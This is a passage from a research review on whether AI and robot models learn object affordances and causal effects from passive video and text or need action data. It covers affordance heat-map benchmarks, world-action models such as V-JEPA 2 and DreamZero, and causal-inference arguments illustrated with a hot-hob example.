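| Luo and colleagues | Photographs of people using objects | 1.787 | 0.285 | 0.829 |
| *LOCATE* | Photographs of people using objects | 1.405 | 0.372 | 1.157 |
| Moon and colleagues | Photographs of people using objects | 1.243 | 0.405 | 1.368 |
| Tang and colleagues | Labels made with GPT-4o and DINOv2 | 1.878 | 0.407 | 1.092 |
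| Zhang, Li and Zhang, verbs only | None | 1.825 | 0.271 | 1.050 |
| Zhang, Li and Zhang, verbs and parts | None | 1.493 | 0.326 | 1.090 |

Adding the parts improved all three scores. Zhang, Li and Zhang call the result competitive with weakly supervised methods, which is true of the older ones. On every measure, it scores better than Luo and colleagues' method but worse than *LOCATE*. The paper's comparison omits Moon and colleagues' method, which scores much better. UAD's poor KLD is partly due to the blurred labels, which spill over the edges of the object. UAD gives those background pixels values near zero, which greatly worsens its KLD.

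The exact scores matter less for the argument than that the combined system works as well as it does. Flux learned to generate pictures that fit their descriptions, and in doing so it learned to link verbs with places, though nobody trained it to find handles. This is much as the argument from prediction would suggest.

### Sorting objects by what they enable

Heat maps show where to act on an object, but somebody who asks for a container first needs to know which objects qualify. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, tackle this with a functional latent space. A latent space is the space of vectors in which a model places its inputs, and CLIP's holds both images and text. Their system, A4D, draws a line through it for each affordance, from the vector for a description of its absence, z₋, to the vector for a description of its presence, z₊. The position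 of an image z along this line is

λ = ⟨z − z₋, u⟩ / ‖u‖², where u = z₊ − z₋

so that λ is 0 at the "absent" end and 1 at the "present" end. The system answers yes if λ is above ½. If the line for "containable" works, a bucket and a freezer bag should both land near 1.

The lines hardly work in off-the-shelf CLIP, which answered only 48.1% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Siva and colleagues then fine-tuned it on a small set of labelled images, pulling each image towards the correct end of the line. Accuracy rose to 94.2% on familiar kinds of object and 86.3% on unfamiliar kinds, where GPT-5.4, a general VLM, scored 79.4%.

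A4D did much worse with affordances it hadn't trained on. It scored about 61% on these, whether or not the objects were familiar, while GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% on familiar objects and 82.5% on unfamiliar ones. In a separate test, 16 labelled examples raised A4D's average accuracy on a new affordance from about 70% to over 92%.

So A4D learned a handful of distinctions that carry over to new objects, but not a general ability to recognize what objects make possible. Even this transfer is hard to interpret, because an unfamiliar kind of container may look like a familiar one, as a bucket looks like a bin. A set of colanders and bowls would better test whether the space follows function or appearance. GPT-5.4's results are better evidence for learning from passive data, since it did well on affordances that this experiment had not prepared it for. VLMs do less well on some other question-answering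 tests about how objects are used.

### Habit or function

A model might highlight the handle of a mug as the place to grasp it because hands usually go there. Or it might have learned why hands go there, which is that the handle is stiff, firmly attached and cooler than the side of the mug. For an ordinary mug of tea, both kinds of knowledge produce the same heat map. But suppose the handle has snapped off and somebody has balanced it back in place. A model that had learned only where hands usually go would still highlight the handle, while one that knew how handles work would highlight the body of the mug.

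AGD20K scores do not separate knowledge of function from knowledge of human habit, and the labels are weighted towards habit. Luo and colleagues' annotators placed more points where people interact with an object more often. Tang and colleagues noticed that the correct answer for hitting with an axe is the handle, where the hands go, although the head does the hitting. For holding a cup, only the handle counts, although people often hold cups by the body. To score UAD fairly, Tang and colleagues reworded the axe instruction to ask for the handle. Without that hint, a model that knew exactly how axes work could have lost marks for pointing to the head. The scores in the table therefore measure agreement with human habits at least as much as knowledge of function. Flux's attention to verbs is ambiguous in the same way, because it is concentrated where hands and objects meet.

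In a smaller but more informative experiment, Zhang, Li and Zhang took DINO's description of a patch of mug handle and looked for matches elsewhere. When the image showed little except ring shapes, every ring matched, whatever its material or colour, but when whole objects were visible, the match weakened for rings that were not part of a cup. The model represents the shape that fingers go through, but its recognition of the object can override this. This is a drawback for anyone who needs an unusual object to do a familiar job.

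Improvised tools are a better test, because the habitual answer is often wrong. Deng, Liu and Hsu (2026), in *GROW²*, built a system for cases such as cutting a cake without a knife. A VLM, GPT-5.2, looks at the scene and chooses an object to use, the part to grip, the part to apply to the target and the part of the target it should touch. Other vision models then find those parts in three dimensions. The edge of a plate will cut cake, and so might the edge of a dustpan, but Deng and colleagues want the robot to prefer the plate. Local shape isn't enough to make that choice, but a model can make it if it knows that dustpans are used on dirty floors, which people have written plenty about.

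In 100 simulated scenes, the system succeeded 86.7% of the time. UAD succeeded 47.0% of the time, even though the researchers told it which tool to use, and it failed every lifting task, where the right part of the tool has to meet the right part of the target. Systems that looked for the object most similar to a demonstrated tool often chose the wrong one. These results show that a VLM's knowledge goes beyond where hands usually rest, but not that it works out new uses from physical principles, since people also write about cutting cake without a knife and the VLM may have learned from such text. The VLM also didn't have to work out the movements, because the researchers specified key positions for each type of task and a motion planner filled in the rest.

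*GroundBench* (2026) separated the two another way, by keeping the picture and changing the question to name a real but less usual part of the same object. GPT-5 followed the change in 86% of pairs, but failed every time the right action changed from a push to a vertical lift. Removing the image did not lower its score on the standard questions, which suggests that it answered many of them from the name of the part.

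A model can also learn to predict what happens after contact, as well as where hands go. In *AFUN*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark where to act and to draw the path that the object, or part of it, will then follow, such as the arc of a microwave door. Its 59,867 training examples came from recordings of people and robots, simulations and scans of real rooms. Across eight test sets, the areas it marked overlapped with the correct ones by 69.3% on average, against 45.4% for the best rival. A real robot arm that followed its predictions, with separate software to plan the grip, succeeded in 90% of attempts at four tasks, including opening a drawer and taking the lid off a pot. Recordings can therefore teach a model some of what an action does, and robots that learn from video depend on this.

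The model struggled with a spray bottle and a car's sun visor. Wang and colleagues put this down to the training data, which contained nothing similar. But a spray bottle's trigger is a short lever, and a sun visor turns on a hinge, much like a door. The model had learned how doors move but didn't apply that to the visor.

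## The case for mostly watching, with a little action at the end

Many roboticists take a position between these two. They think a learner can learn how the world behaves by watching video, since a dropped cup falls no matter who drops it. But a robot can't learn from video of people what its own commands do, such as how far its gripper moves when the motors receive a certain signal. On this view, a robot needs action data mainly to learn the effects of its commands, and a small amount is enough.

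One prominent supporter is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who in 2022 set out the goal of machines that learn to understand the world and act in it largely by observation. For roboticists, part of the attraction is that human data is easier to collect. Somebody has to steer a robot through every movement to record it at work, whereas a person can wear a camera on their head while doing the washing-up. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an earlier project, EgoMimic, in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 an hour with a robot. Two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data also gave better results than three hours of robot data.

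### How V-JEPA 2 goes from video to movement

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a system from Meta that keeps the two kinds of learning apart. LeCun is one of the researchers. The first stage uses more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, with no record of anybody's actions. Software cuts each clip into small blocks and hides some of them. A network called an encoder, E, turns the visible part of the clip, x, into vectors, and a second network, P, predicts the vectors for the hidden blocks. Training reduces the error

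‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where Δ marks the positions of the hidden blocks, y is the full clip, and the double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without some such device, the encoder could make prediction trivial by describing every clip in the same way, the same shortcut that the poking robot's inverse model ruled out. Because the system predicts vectors and not pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field.

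In the second stage, Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder, so that what it learned from video doesn't change. They then train a new action-conditioned predictor, F, which estimates the vectors for the next frame from the current frame, the state of the gripper and the action. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. They train F on less than 62 hours of DROID's recordings, in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The recordings include failures, and the researchers used no labels for the task or for success.

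To use the system, a person supplies a photograph of the result they want. The encoder turns the photograph into vectors, z*, and the robot searches for the action a that minimises

‖F(a; s, z) − z*‖₁

where s is the gripper's current state and z is the encoder's description of the current camera image. In timed tests, the robot tried 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, concentrating each new round around the best candidates from the one before. It then made the best move, took another picture and planned again. It looked only one move ahead, and planning each move took 16 seconds.

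Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data to DROID, making ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learned to copy actions, first from more than a million recorded robot movements and then from all of DROID.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with its action predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
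| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 matched or beat Octo on every task with far less action data, as the intermediate view predicts. But it was far from reliable. To lift the cup, the robot usually had to put one finger inside and grip the rim, so a slightly inaccurate movement missed it. The box was wide enough that the fingers had to open precisely. For the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate steps, so the robot didn't have to work out that it must grasp the object before moving it.

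The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. The robot's base was often out of the picture, so the predictor had no clear sign of which way the arm's directions ran, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. Action data is supposed to teach the link between a command and its visible result, and sixty-two hours of it taught the predictor that link only approximately.

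Training on more video doesn't guarantee that a model can handle objects. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to the same robot recordings. In one laboratory, it reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. The comparison doesn't isolate what each model had learned, though, because Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates for each move and still took four minutes to plan it.

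### Models that predict the video and the movement together

V-JEPA 2 has to search for every move. A world-action model avoids the search by predicting future video and the robot actions that go with it. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present NVIDIA's version, DreamZero, and split its task into two parts:

p(o, a | h) = p(o | h) · p(a | o, h)

Here o is the upcoming video, a is the upcoming actions, and h is everything the model is given, including earlier frames and the instruction. The first factor predicts how the scene will unfold, which a model can learn partly from video of anyone. The second is an inverse model, which computes the commands that would make the robot do what the video shows, so it depends on the robot's body. The equation is true of any probabilities, so it shows how to divide the work but not that the second part is easy.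 DreamZero learns both parts in a single network.

DreamZero began as Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator trained on web-scale video. Ye and colleagues then trained it on about 500 hours of recordings in which people steered a two-armed robot around homes, shops, restaurants and offices. The model predicts 1.6 seconds of video and movement at a time. As the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors in one prediction don't carry over into the next.

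On ten tasks absent from the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress, a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks. Its best result was 85.7%, for taking a hat off a mannequin. Ye and colleagues compared it with vision-language-action models, which also turn images and instructions into movement but start from a VLM. Those trained on the same 500 hours, with no earlier robot data, scored less than 1%. The best of those first trained on thousands of hours of other robot recordings scored 16.3%.

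This is some of the best evidence that models learn something about movement from video that they don't learn from photographs and text. DreamZero and the first group of rivals were trained on the same action data, and the main difference in their training was their pretraining data. But only DreamZero was designed to predict video, so the size of the gap doesn't measure the value of video data alone.

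In most of DreamZero's failures, the robot accurately carried out the movement in the video it had predicted, but that movement was wrong. This fits the idea that a robot's own commands are the easier part to learn. Variety in the action data still mattered. In a smaller experiment, training on 500 hours of varied recordings gave 50% progress on simple tasks, compared with 33% for 500 hours of repetitive ones.

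If DreamZero lacks knowledge of the task, more watching should help. Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of first-person video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, without any record of their movements. Average progress on those nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so chance may account for part of the gain, but the gain is large for 12 minutes of video.

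*Most of the Way There* (2026) reports that a model can also learn to predict the results of a robot's actions from little action data. Its model, Dianjing, adapts a general video generator using about 65 hours of action-labelled recordings from two robots. It predicted the results of real robot movements better than DreamDojo, which had trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video.

### Demonstrations teach only the usual movements

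Like the cook on film, people who steer robots seldom do anything pointless, such as moving the arm to the left of a pan to see what happens. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OPENWAM*, tested how much a model misses as a result. Their model, OpenWAM, starts from a general video generator and then trains on more than 10,000 hours of video of robots and people without action labels. Only after that does it learn from demonstrations with actions. (Another group published a different model called *OpenWAM* (2026) a month earlier, trained on 6,369 hours of human and robot recordings.)

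Training on video without actions helped a good deal. On a set of long simulated tasks, the original generator reached 68.4% success after training on demonstrations, while the version first trained on the 10,000 hours of video reached 97.8%. Part of that gain may come from a design change at the same stage, which made the model predict each moment only from earlier ones.

Yu and colleagues then reset the simulator to moments from the demonstrations and ran alternative movements from there, so the model could learn from several futures that began in the same place. They tested it by giving it one starting scene and one action at a time, and checking which of 16 real outcomes its prediction most resembled. A model that had learned only from demonstrations matched the right outcome 21.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for one that had learned from the alternatives. Guessing would give about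 6%.

The alternatives also improved control. The researchers adapted the video part of the system to four new tasks but left the inverse model unchanged. The robot succeeded in 21.5% of attempts when the inverse model had learned only from demonstrations, and in 84.0% when its training also included alternatives. The gain was this large only when the inverse model received just the current state and the predicted video. A version that also received the instruction and the earlier frames went from 44.5% to 47.0%. It may have learned to infer the usual movement from the task instead of inferring it from the video.

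So a model can have thousands of hours of video and a set of labelled demonstrations and still be poor at telling apart the results of different actions. *Kairos* (2026), a report on another world-action model, lists whether its model can "distinguish the consequences of different actions" as still to be tested. But the alternatives that helped OpenWAM were generated in advance by software, so the model benefited from a wider range of actions rather than from choosing them itself.

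### How much video, and how little action

The amounts of data behind these results vary enormously, and the boundary between watching and acting is not always where the word "video" suggests.

| Model | Video without action labels | Recordings with action labels |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1 million hours | Less than 62 hours of a robot arm |
| DreamZero | Web-scale video | About 500 hours of a two-armed robot |
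| Dianjing | The training video of a general generator | About 65 hours of two robots |
| OpenWAM (Yu and colleagues) | The training video of a general generator, then more than 10,000 hours of robots and people | Demonstrations of the tasks and, in some tests, alternative movements |
| HumanWAM-Vanilla | The training video of a general generator | 50,000 hours of people's hands, then 50 robot demonstrations per task |

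HumanWAM-Vanilla comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, who set out to measure how a robot's success depends on hours of human video. They trained copies of a model on between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person video, gave each copy the same robot demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks, and tested it. Success followed a simple pattern:

success rate = a + b log₁₀ H

where H is the number of hours, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in hours therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. In one set of experiments, it added about 16 points when the robot faced backgrounds and table surfaces that the demonstrations had not shown. The curve gives no sign of a ceiling within the range tested, but it makes progress expensive, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours would add only as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

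The gains came mainly in unfamiliar surroundings. In a second set of experiments, success in the scenes used for the demonstrations stayed between 87% and 89% at every scale. With new backgrounds, it rose from 49.1% at 100 hours of footage to 73.2% at 50,000, and when clutter, lighting and table height varied too, it rose from 21.5% to 42.9%. Success also rose faster when the added hours covered new tasks and places than when they only added more footage of the same ones.

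Human recordings also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed. In tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human recordings and five robot demonstrations per task beat a model trained on 50 demonstrations per task and no human recordings. On real robots, with changed lighting and tablecloths, average success on four tasks was 2.5% without the human recordings and 67.5% with all 50,000 hours.

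Other studies found the same trend in physical robots. In *SWAM* (2026), a robot failed every task when its model had no video pretraining. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased human recordings in steps from zero to 7,831 hours, and success on four tasks rose at each step. *ZEGO* (2026) cites a report on Dyna-2, a system whose average score on 14 physical tasks rose from 20% to 53% as human video increased from 1,000 to 1 million hours.

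Much of the video behind these curves came with data about actions, so the curves don't prove that watching is nearly enough. All 50,000 hours of Ma and colleagues' video came with a record of where the hands were and how they moved. A headset had tracked the hands in some recordings, and software had estimated the wrists' positions from internet video for most of the rest. The model learned to predict these movements in the same format it later used for a robot's gripper. GigaWorld-Policy-0.6's human recordings also came with hand-movement data.

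Ma and colleagues tested how much the hand movements mattered by training on the same 1,000 hours of human footage with and without them. With new backgrounds, the model trained on video alone succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, compared with 34.8% for a model that also learned to predict the hand movements in about half of the footage. Longer training left the video-only score near 13% but raised the other model's score from 30.0% to 40.4% over the same period. In familiar scenes, the video-only model scored 70.4%, barely more than the 69.5% of a model not trained on the human footage.

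In this experiment, nearly all the benefit depended on knowing how the hands moved. But both versions started from a general video generator, so the experiment doesn't show what a robot could do without any video. The result is also limited because, in most of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the part of the model that produced actions couldn't see the video that the other part predicted. DreamZero, which links the two closely, did gain from unlabelled video.

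*LAPT-Scale* (2026) suggests that measured hand movements may not be the best form of action information. It compares them with latent actions, which are codes that a network infers from how a scene changes between frames. On three real tasks, a robot trained without human video succeeded in 55.0% of attempts. With hand movements as the training signal, success rose to 75.0% at 3,000 hours of video, then fell back to 55.0% at 5,000. With the latent actions from *LAPT-Scale*, success kept rising, to 85.0%. So Ma and colleagues' result may show that a model has to represent actions in some form while it watches, not that it needs measurements of them.

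Estimated hand movements are still passive data, but they can give a model that is "mostly watching" a good deal of information about action. The "little action" at the end can also involve a lot of robot data. To get a robot to attempt real tasks without any demonstrations of them, Ma and colleagues combined 45,900 hours of human recordings with 14,600 hours of robot recordings. The human recordings raised average success on 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%. *HubEgo-100K* also cites a project, DexWild, in which too large a share of human data made the robot perform worse.

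### What a robot's own failures add

People or software chose the actions in all of these systems. Chen and colleagues' robots, whose success on seven tasks rose from 40% to 81%, also learned from their own attempts. Comparisons within the study help separate the effects of watching from those of practice.

The system has three models. One proposes actions, one predicts what an action will do, and one estimates how close a scene is to success. All three began with about a million samples of human video, again with hand positions from labels or software estimates. A robot then practised by itself for three hours on simple things such as closing drawers, making about 400 attempts. For each task, people gave it 25 demonstrations, and then it made two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, but never showed the robot what it should have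 done.

Most of the comparisons cover the five tasks that a mobile robot performed.

| What the system learned from | Average success on five tasks |
|---|---|
| Human video and demonstrations, with no attempts of its own | 41.3% |
| Everything except the human video | 52.0% |
| Everything except corrections to failed attempts | 62.7% |
| Everything except the three hours of general practice | 65.3% |
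| Everything | 85.3% |

Learning which of the robot's own attempts had gone better added about 21 points, even without corrections. Corrections added about 23 more. They depended on watching as well as practice, because the models that chose them had first learned from human video. Neither practice nor video could replace the other, at least in these amounts.

The robot's own attempts produced failures that the demonstrations had never contained. In a task with a microwave, the robot at first gripped an object badly. After one round of correction it gripped properly but made a different mistake when it put the object down, which the second round fixed. These mistakes would have been hard to film in advance because they depended on what this robot had learned so far. The result supports a stronger role for interaction than V-JEPA 2 does, because it shows that a robot's own attempts can reveal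 errors that remain after a lot of watching.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the predicted corrections worked. They put the robot back into 30 situations where it had failed and had it try corrections that the models had ranked. The top-ranked corrections succeeded in 19 cases, the middle-ranked in 10, and the lowest-ranked in one. So the models had learned something about the consequences of actions, although their top choice still failed in more than a third of cases.

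They did worst where the damage was permanent. The researchers examined 37 failed attempts, and in eight the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. The system should have offered no correction in those cases, but 18% of the moments it examined still passed all its checks and went into training. These made up only about 7% of the training corrections, so they had little effect on the average. But a robot that sometimes mistakes permanent damage for a recoverable slip lacks a distinction people rely on when they call something a hazard.

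### From control to concepts

A robot that can lift a cup by its rim could lift a small sieve with much the same grip and arm movement. Its success at grasping therefore doesn't show that it could tell a container from a sieve, since the difference appears only when somebody pours in water.

The way people set tasks for these robots makes the difference even harder to see. V-JEPA 2 receives a photograph of the desired result, so a person has already chosen the object and where it should go. If the photograph shows a sieve on a shelf, the robot will try to match it, even if the person wanted something to hold soup. DreamZero packs fruit into a bag and puts a pen into a holder, but the instructions name both containers, and the fruit would stay in a string bag just as well. The robot can do these tasks without finding out whether something is a container.

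Ye and colleagues noticed that the better-trained models they compared with DreamZero often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. Some of the scores therefore include partial credit for this habit rather than for following the instruction.

Another obstacle is that these models work with short spans of video. V-JEPA 2's action predictor learned from four-second clips, and DreamZero keeps only about six seconds of video in memory. A colander empties in that time, but a cracked jar may take all night to leak. A robot can handle everything that happens within a few seconds of its own movements and still have learned nothing from its action data about slow failures like the jar's.

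V-JEPA 2 may have learned more about what objects are for than its grasping shows. Assran and colleagues also tested the video-trained part on recordings of people cooking, where it had to predict what the cook would do one second later. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. When the cook was about to wash a sink, its guesses also included turning on the water. That guess could reflect what it had learned about the function of objects, or only about people's habits.

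Failures here are as hard to interpret as failures to carry water in cupped hands. V-JEPA 2 failed to grasp the box in three quarters of attempts, partly because the task needs precise control of the gripper. Those failures don't show whether it could have predicted that the box would hold potatoes.

Models that predict video avoid the problem of clumsy robot hands, because people can inspect the predicted outcome without waiting for the robot to carry out the action. A researcher could show such a model a jug above a bowl, then above a colander, then above a colander lined with cling film, specify the same pouring movement each time, and see where it predicts the water will go. Yu and colleagues use a similar test of control, which starts from one scene, varies the action and checks whether the model predicts the matching outcome. Keeping the action the same and varying the vessel would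 instead test whether the model has learned what a container does.

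## Whether observation can show what would happen if one acted

People on film mostly know what they are doing, which can make a dangerous thing look safe. Suppose a model learns about hobs from 1,000 clips of cooks, and that a hob burns anyone who touches it if and only if it is hot.

| State of the hob | Clips | Clips in which the cook touches it | Burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 200 | 2 | 2 |
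| Cold | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 402 | 2 |

Burns follow 2 of the 402 touches, or 0.5%. But if a toddler who knew nothing about hobs put a hand on the hob in each of these kitchens, 200 of the 1,000 touches would cause burns, or 20%. The first figure is P(burn | touch), the chance of a burn in clips where the cook happens to touch the hob. The second is P(burn | do(touch)), the chance of a burn if something makes the touch happen whatever state the hob is in. The figures differ by a factor of forty because the cooks knew which hobs were hot and kept their hands away.

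The clips show cooks acting, so they record interventions of a kind. But a viewer can infer an action's effect directly from a film only if the person's choice to act was unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Cooks choose carefully when to touch a hob, so the clips are poor evidence of what touching one does in general.

### When the clips show whether the hob is hot

If hot hobs glow, a model can correct for the cooks' caution with the adjustment formula:

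P(burn | do(touch)) = Σₛ P(burn | touch, s) P(s)

Here s is the state of the hob, and the sum runs over hot and cold. Both touches on hot hobs caused burns and none of the 400 on cold hobs did, so the formula gives (2/2 × 0.2) + (0/400 × 0.8) = 0.2. The model has reached the same 20% as the toddler without touching anything.

The formula comes from splitting the probability of what happens in a clip into three factors:

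P(s) × P(touch | s) × P(burn | touch, s)

The middle factor describes the cooks' habits. Making the touch happen regardless removes that factor and leaves the other two unchanged. Summing over hot and cold then gives the formula. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop this mathematics, reviews the tools for inferring the effects of interventions in *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (2010).

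The correction works only if the clips include touches in every state. Here the model's only evidence about touching hot hobs comes from two clips. If the cooks had been slightly more careful, there would be no such clips, and the formula would give 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

The state s that the model adjusts for must also cover whatever affects both the touching and the burning, and leave out anything that results from the touch. If the model adjusted instead for whether the cook later runs cold water over a hand, which happens only after a burn, the formula would give 0.2%, even further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. The table of counts doesn't show which variable to adjust for. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes the central task of causal inference as working out when observations can reveal the effect of an intervention, given assumptions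 the researcher writes down as a graph of what causes what.

### When the hob's state leaves no trace

A ceramic hob can look the same hot or cold. The cook knows it is hot because she was using it before the clip began, but the model's data contain only 402 touches, two burns and 598 clips in which nobody touches the hob.

In a different set of kitchens, the hob might be hot in only 5 clips out of 1,000 and the cooks might touch it without thinking. About two of their 402 touches would land on a hot hob, so the clips would look like the first set. But the toddler's risk in these kitchens would be 0.5%, not 20%. A million more clips would give the model a more precise estimate of the 0.5% burn rate among filmed touches, but would not reveal which set of kitchens had been filmed. In the 598 clips without a touch, a touch might have burned every time or never, so the recordings alone show only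 that the toddler's risk is between 0.2% and 60%.

This is the same problem as with the two identical pans, but here it affects what the model learns about hobs in general as well as its judgement of one hob.

Other passive data could supply the missing information. A longer clip might show the pan boiling a minute earlier, or a narrator might say that the hob is still hot, and either would let the model use the formula again. Footage of people who touch hobs without checking would help even more, because their touches approximate the intervention do(touch). The robot that poked objects at random produced data of this kind.

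### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the difficulty is general. They describe a system by a structural causal model, in which a rule sets each variable's value from other variables and unobserved background factors. Questions about any such system fall into three layers. Seeing covers which things tend to occur together, doing covers what would follow from an intervention, and imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently.

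By the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions at the next layer open for almost every structural causal model. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing, because every model has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention, as the two sets of kitchens do.

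Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented drug. Among patients treated under normal practice, survival is 43 percentage points higher for those who took the drug than for those who didn't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The doctors had been good at picking the patients it would help, which made a drug that is harmful on average look like a good one, much as the cooks' skill hid the danger of the hob.

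The theorem shows that only some questions about interventions stay open, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. A learner that adds assumptions about what causes what can often work out the effects of an intervention from observations, as the adjustment formula does. The theorem also applies only to learners that have nothing but observations, whereas the data used to train AI models contains a great many reports of experiments.

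Researchers disagree about how much those reports help. Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only optimises some property of its observed data stays at the layer of association, however clever the objective. On this view, the sentence "don't touch the hob, it stays hot for half an hour" is just more text to predict. But the sentence also states the result of an action, and a model that uses it correctly can give an answer it could not have worked out from the ceramic-hob clips.

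### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply to Pearl that a record of an experiment shows the results of an intervention even to somebody who only reads about it. They also show that a learner can learn how to experiment from such records, which is more general than learning facts.

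Their argument imagines an expert who has worked on many systems of variables and left a record of each. The expert always begins by setting every variable in turn and noting what changes, then uses the results to pursue a goal:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), followed by the best action for the goal

The opening routine is nearly the same every time, so it is easy to copy. A learner that carries it out on a new system gathers the evidence it needs about what causes what. It then only has to draw the right conclusion from that evidence, and nothing in causal theory limits how well it can learn to do so from examples. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a neural network can do this in practice.

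The main test used five variables, A to E. In each episode, software drew a new pattern of causal links. The network had five steps to experiment, then received a cue to make one variable as large as possible. It had learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions, and D never affected E in those recordings, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network could not treat D and E as a familiar pair under new names, because each variable had its own fixed place in the input and its own actions.

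The network scored close to the maximum. A simple rule can also score well, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with those of four simpler strategies. Two used rules of thumb, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value. The other two used correlations between the variables, either taking each variable separately or controlling for the rest. The network's choices agreed significantly more closely with the expert's than with those of any of the four strategies, so it had probably learned to use the links it discovered.

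The network still had to experiment on each new system. Versions that Lampinen and colleagues allowed to watch a system but not intervene did much worse, although watching still helped. The training data also had to be varied. The main experiment used 1,277 patterns of links. With 428, the network coped less well with the missing link, and with 195 it did poorly. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which imitation-trained networks learned the causal arrangements in their training data but failed on new ones.

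### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the player earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature matters. The player can first experiment with a magic wand, for example by changing one object's shape and then picking that object. During training, the network also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, such as that shape was the feature that mattered. Without the explanations, it learned and generalised much less well.

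Explanations could also resolve ambiguity in the examples. In one version, the winning object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so networks couldn't tell from the examples which feature earned the reward. When the unique colour, shape and texture later belonged to different objects, networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. A narrator who says why the cook is keeping her hand off the hob gives a model similar help.

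The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Lampinen and colleagues put the game into words and gave the model four worked examples, in which only two of the three features mattered. The model then played a game in which the third feature mattered. It could identify the new feature and choose correctly, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The result also depended on which examples the model saw. The researchers picked the best of ten sets using games with the two familiar features. Performance fell sharply in one condition when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer.

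A model can learn how to test things without acting, but finding out what a new thing does may still take a test. From books alone, it can learn to check whether a hob is hot by flicking a drop of water at it, or whether a jar leaks by filling it and leaving it on newspaper overnight. It can't learn from that advice whether the jar in front of it leaks. The model needs no test if the answer is visible, as with the holes in a colander, but more reading won't reveal a hidden property that nobody has checked.

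### Later models as experimenters

Later models are much better than Chinchilla at choosing their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and six language models an unfamiliar machine and four objects. In some games, any one of the right objects switched the machine on, while in others it took a combination. GPT-5 worked out both the rule and the right objects in 22 of 24 combination games, compared with 34 of 51 people. When one object was enough, GPT-5 succeeded in all 24 games, and 48 of 51 people succeeded. The weakest model, DeepSeek's chat model, solved one of its 24 combination games. GPT-5's success doesn't show what passive data alone can teach, because OpenAI also trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning.

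The human results show that people can learn less from watching an experiment than from running it. Samiei and colleagues paired each person who ran tests with an observer who saw the same tests and results. In the combination games, 69% of the people who ran the tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. Since both groups had the same evidence, the gap must come from how they used it, perhaps because someone running a test is checking an idea they already have in mind. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% of them were right. The mismatch may have confused them.

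*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in language models. The models study imaginary crystals whose properties affect one another through hidden equations, then predict the frequency of a crystal they have not experimented on. Each model gets one score for its prediction and another, from 0 to 1, for its account of what causes what. With six variables and records to study but no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal account scored only 0.47. When it had a few records and could run its own experiments, it predicted correctly 80% of the time and its causal account scored 0.80. So a model can predict what it will observe very well while being wrong about what an intervention would change. For example, it might correctly expect few burns in kitchen films but wrongly conclude that hobs are safe.

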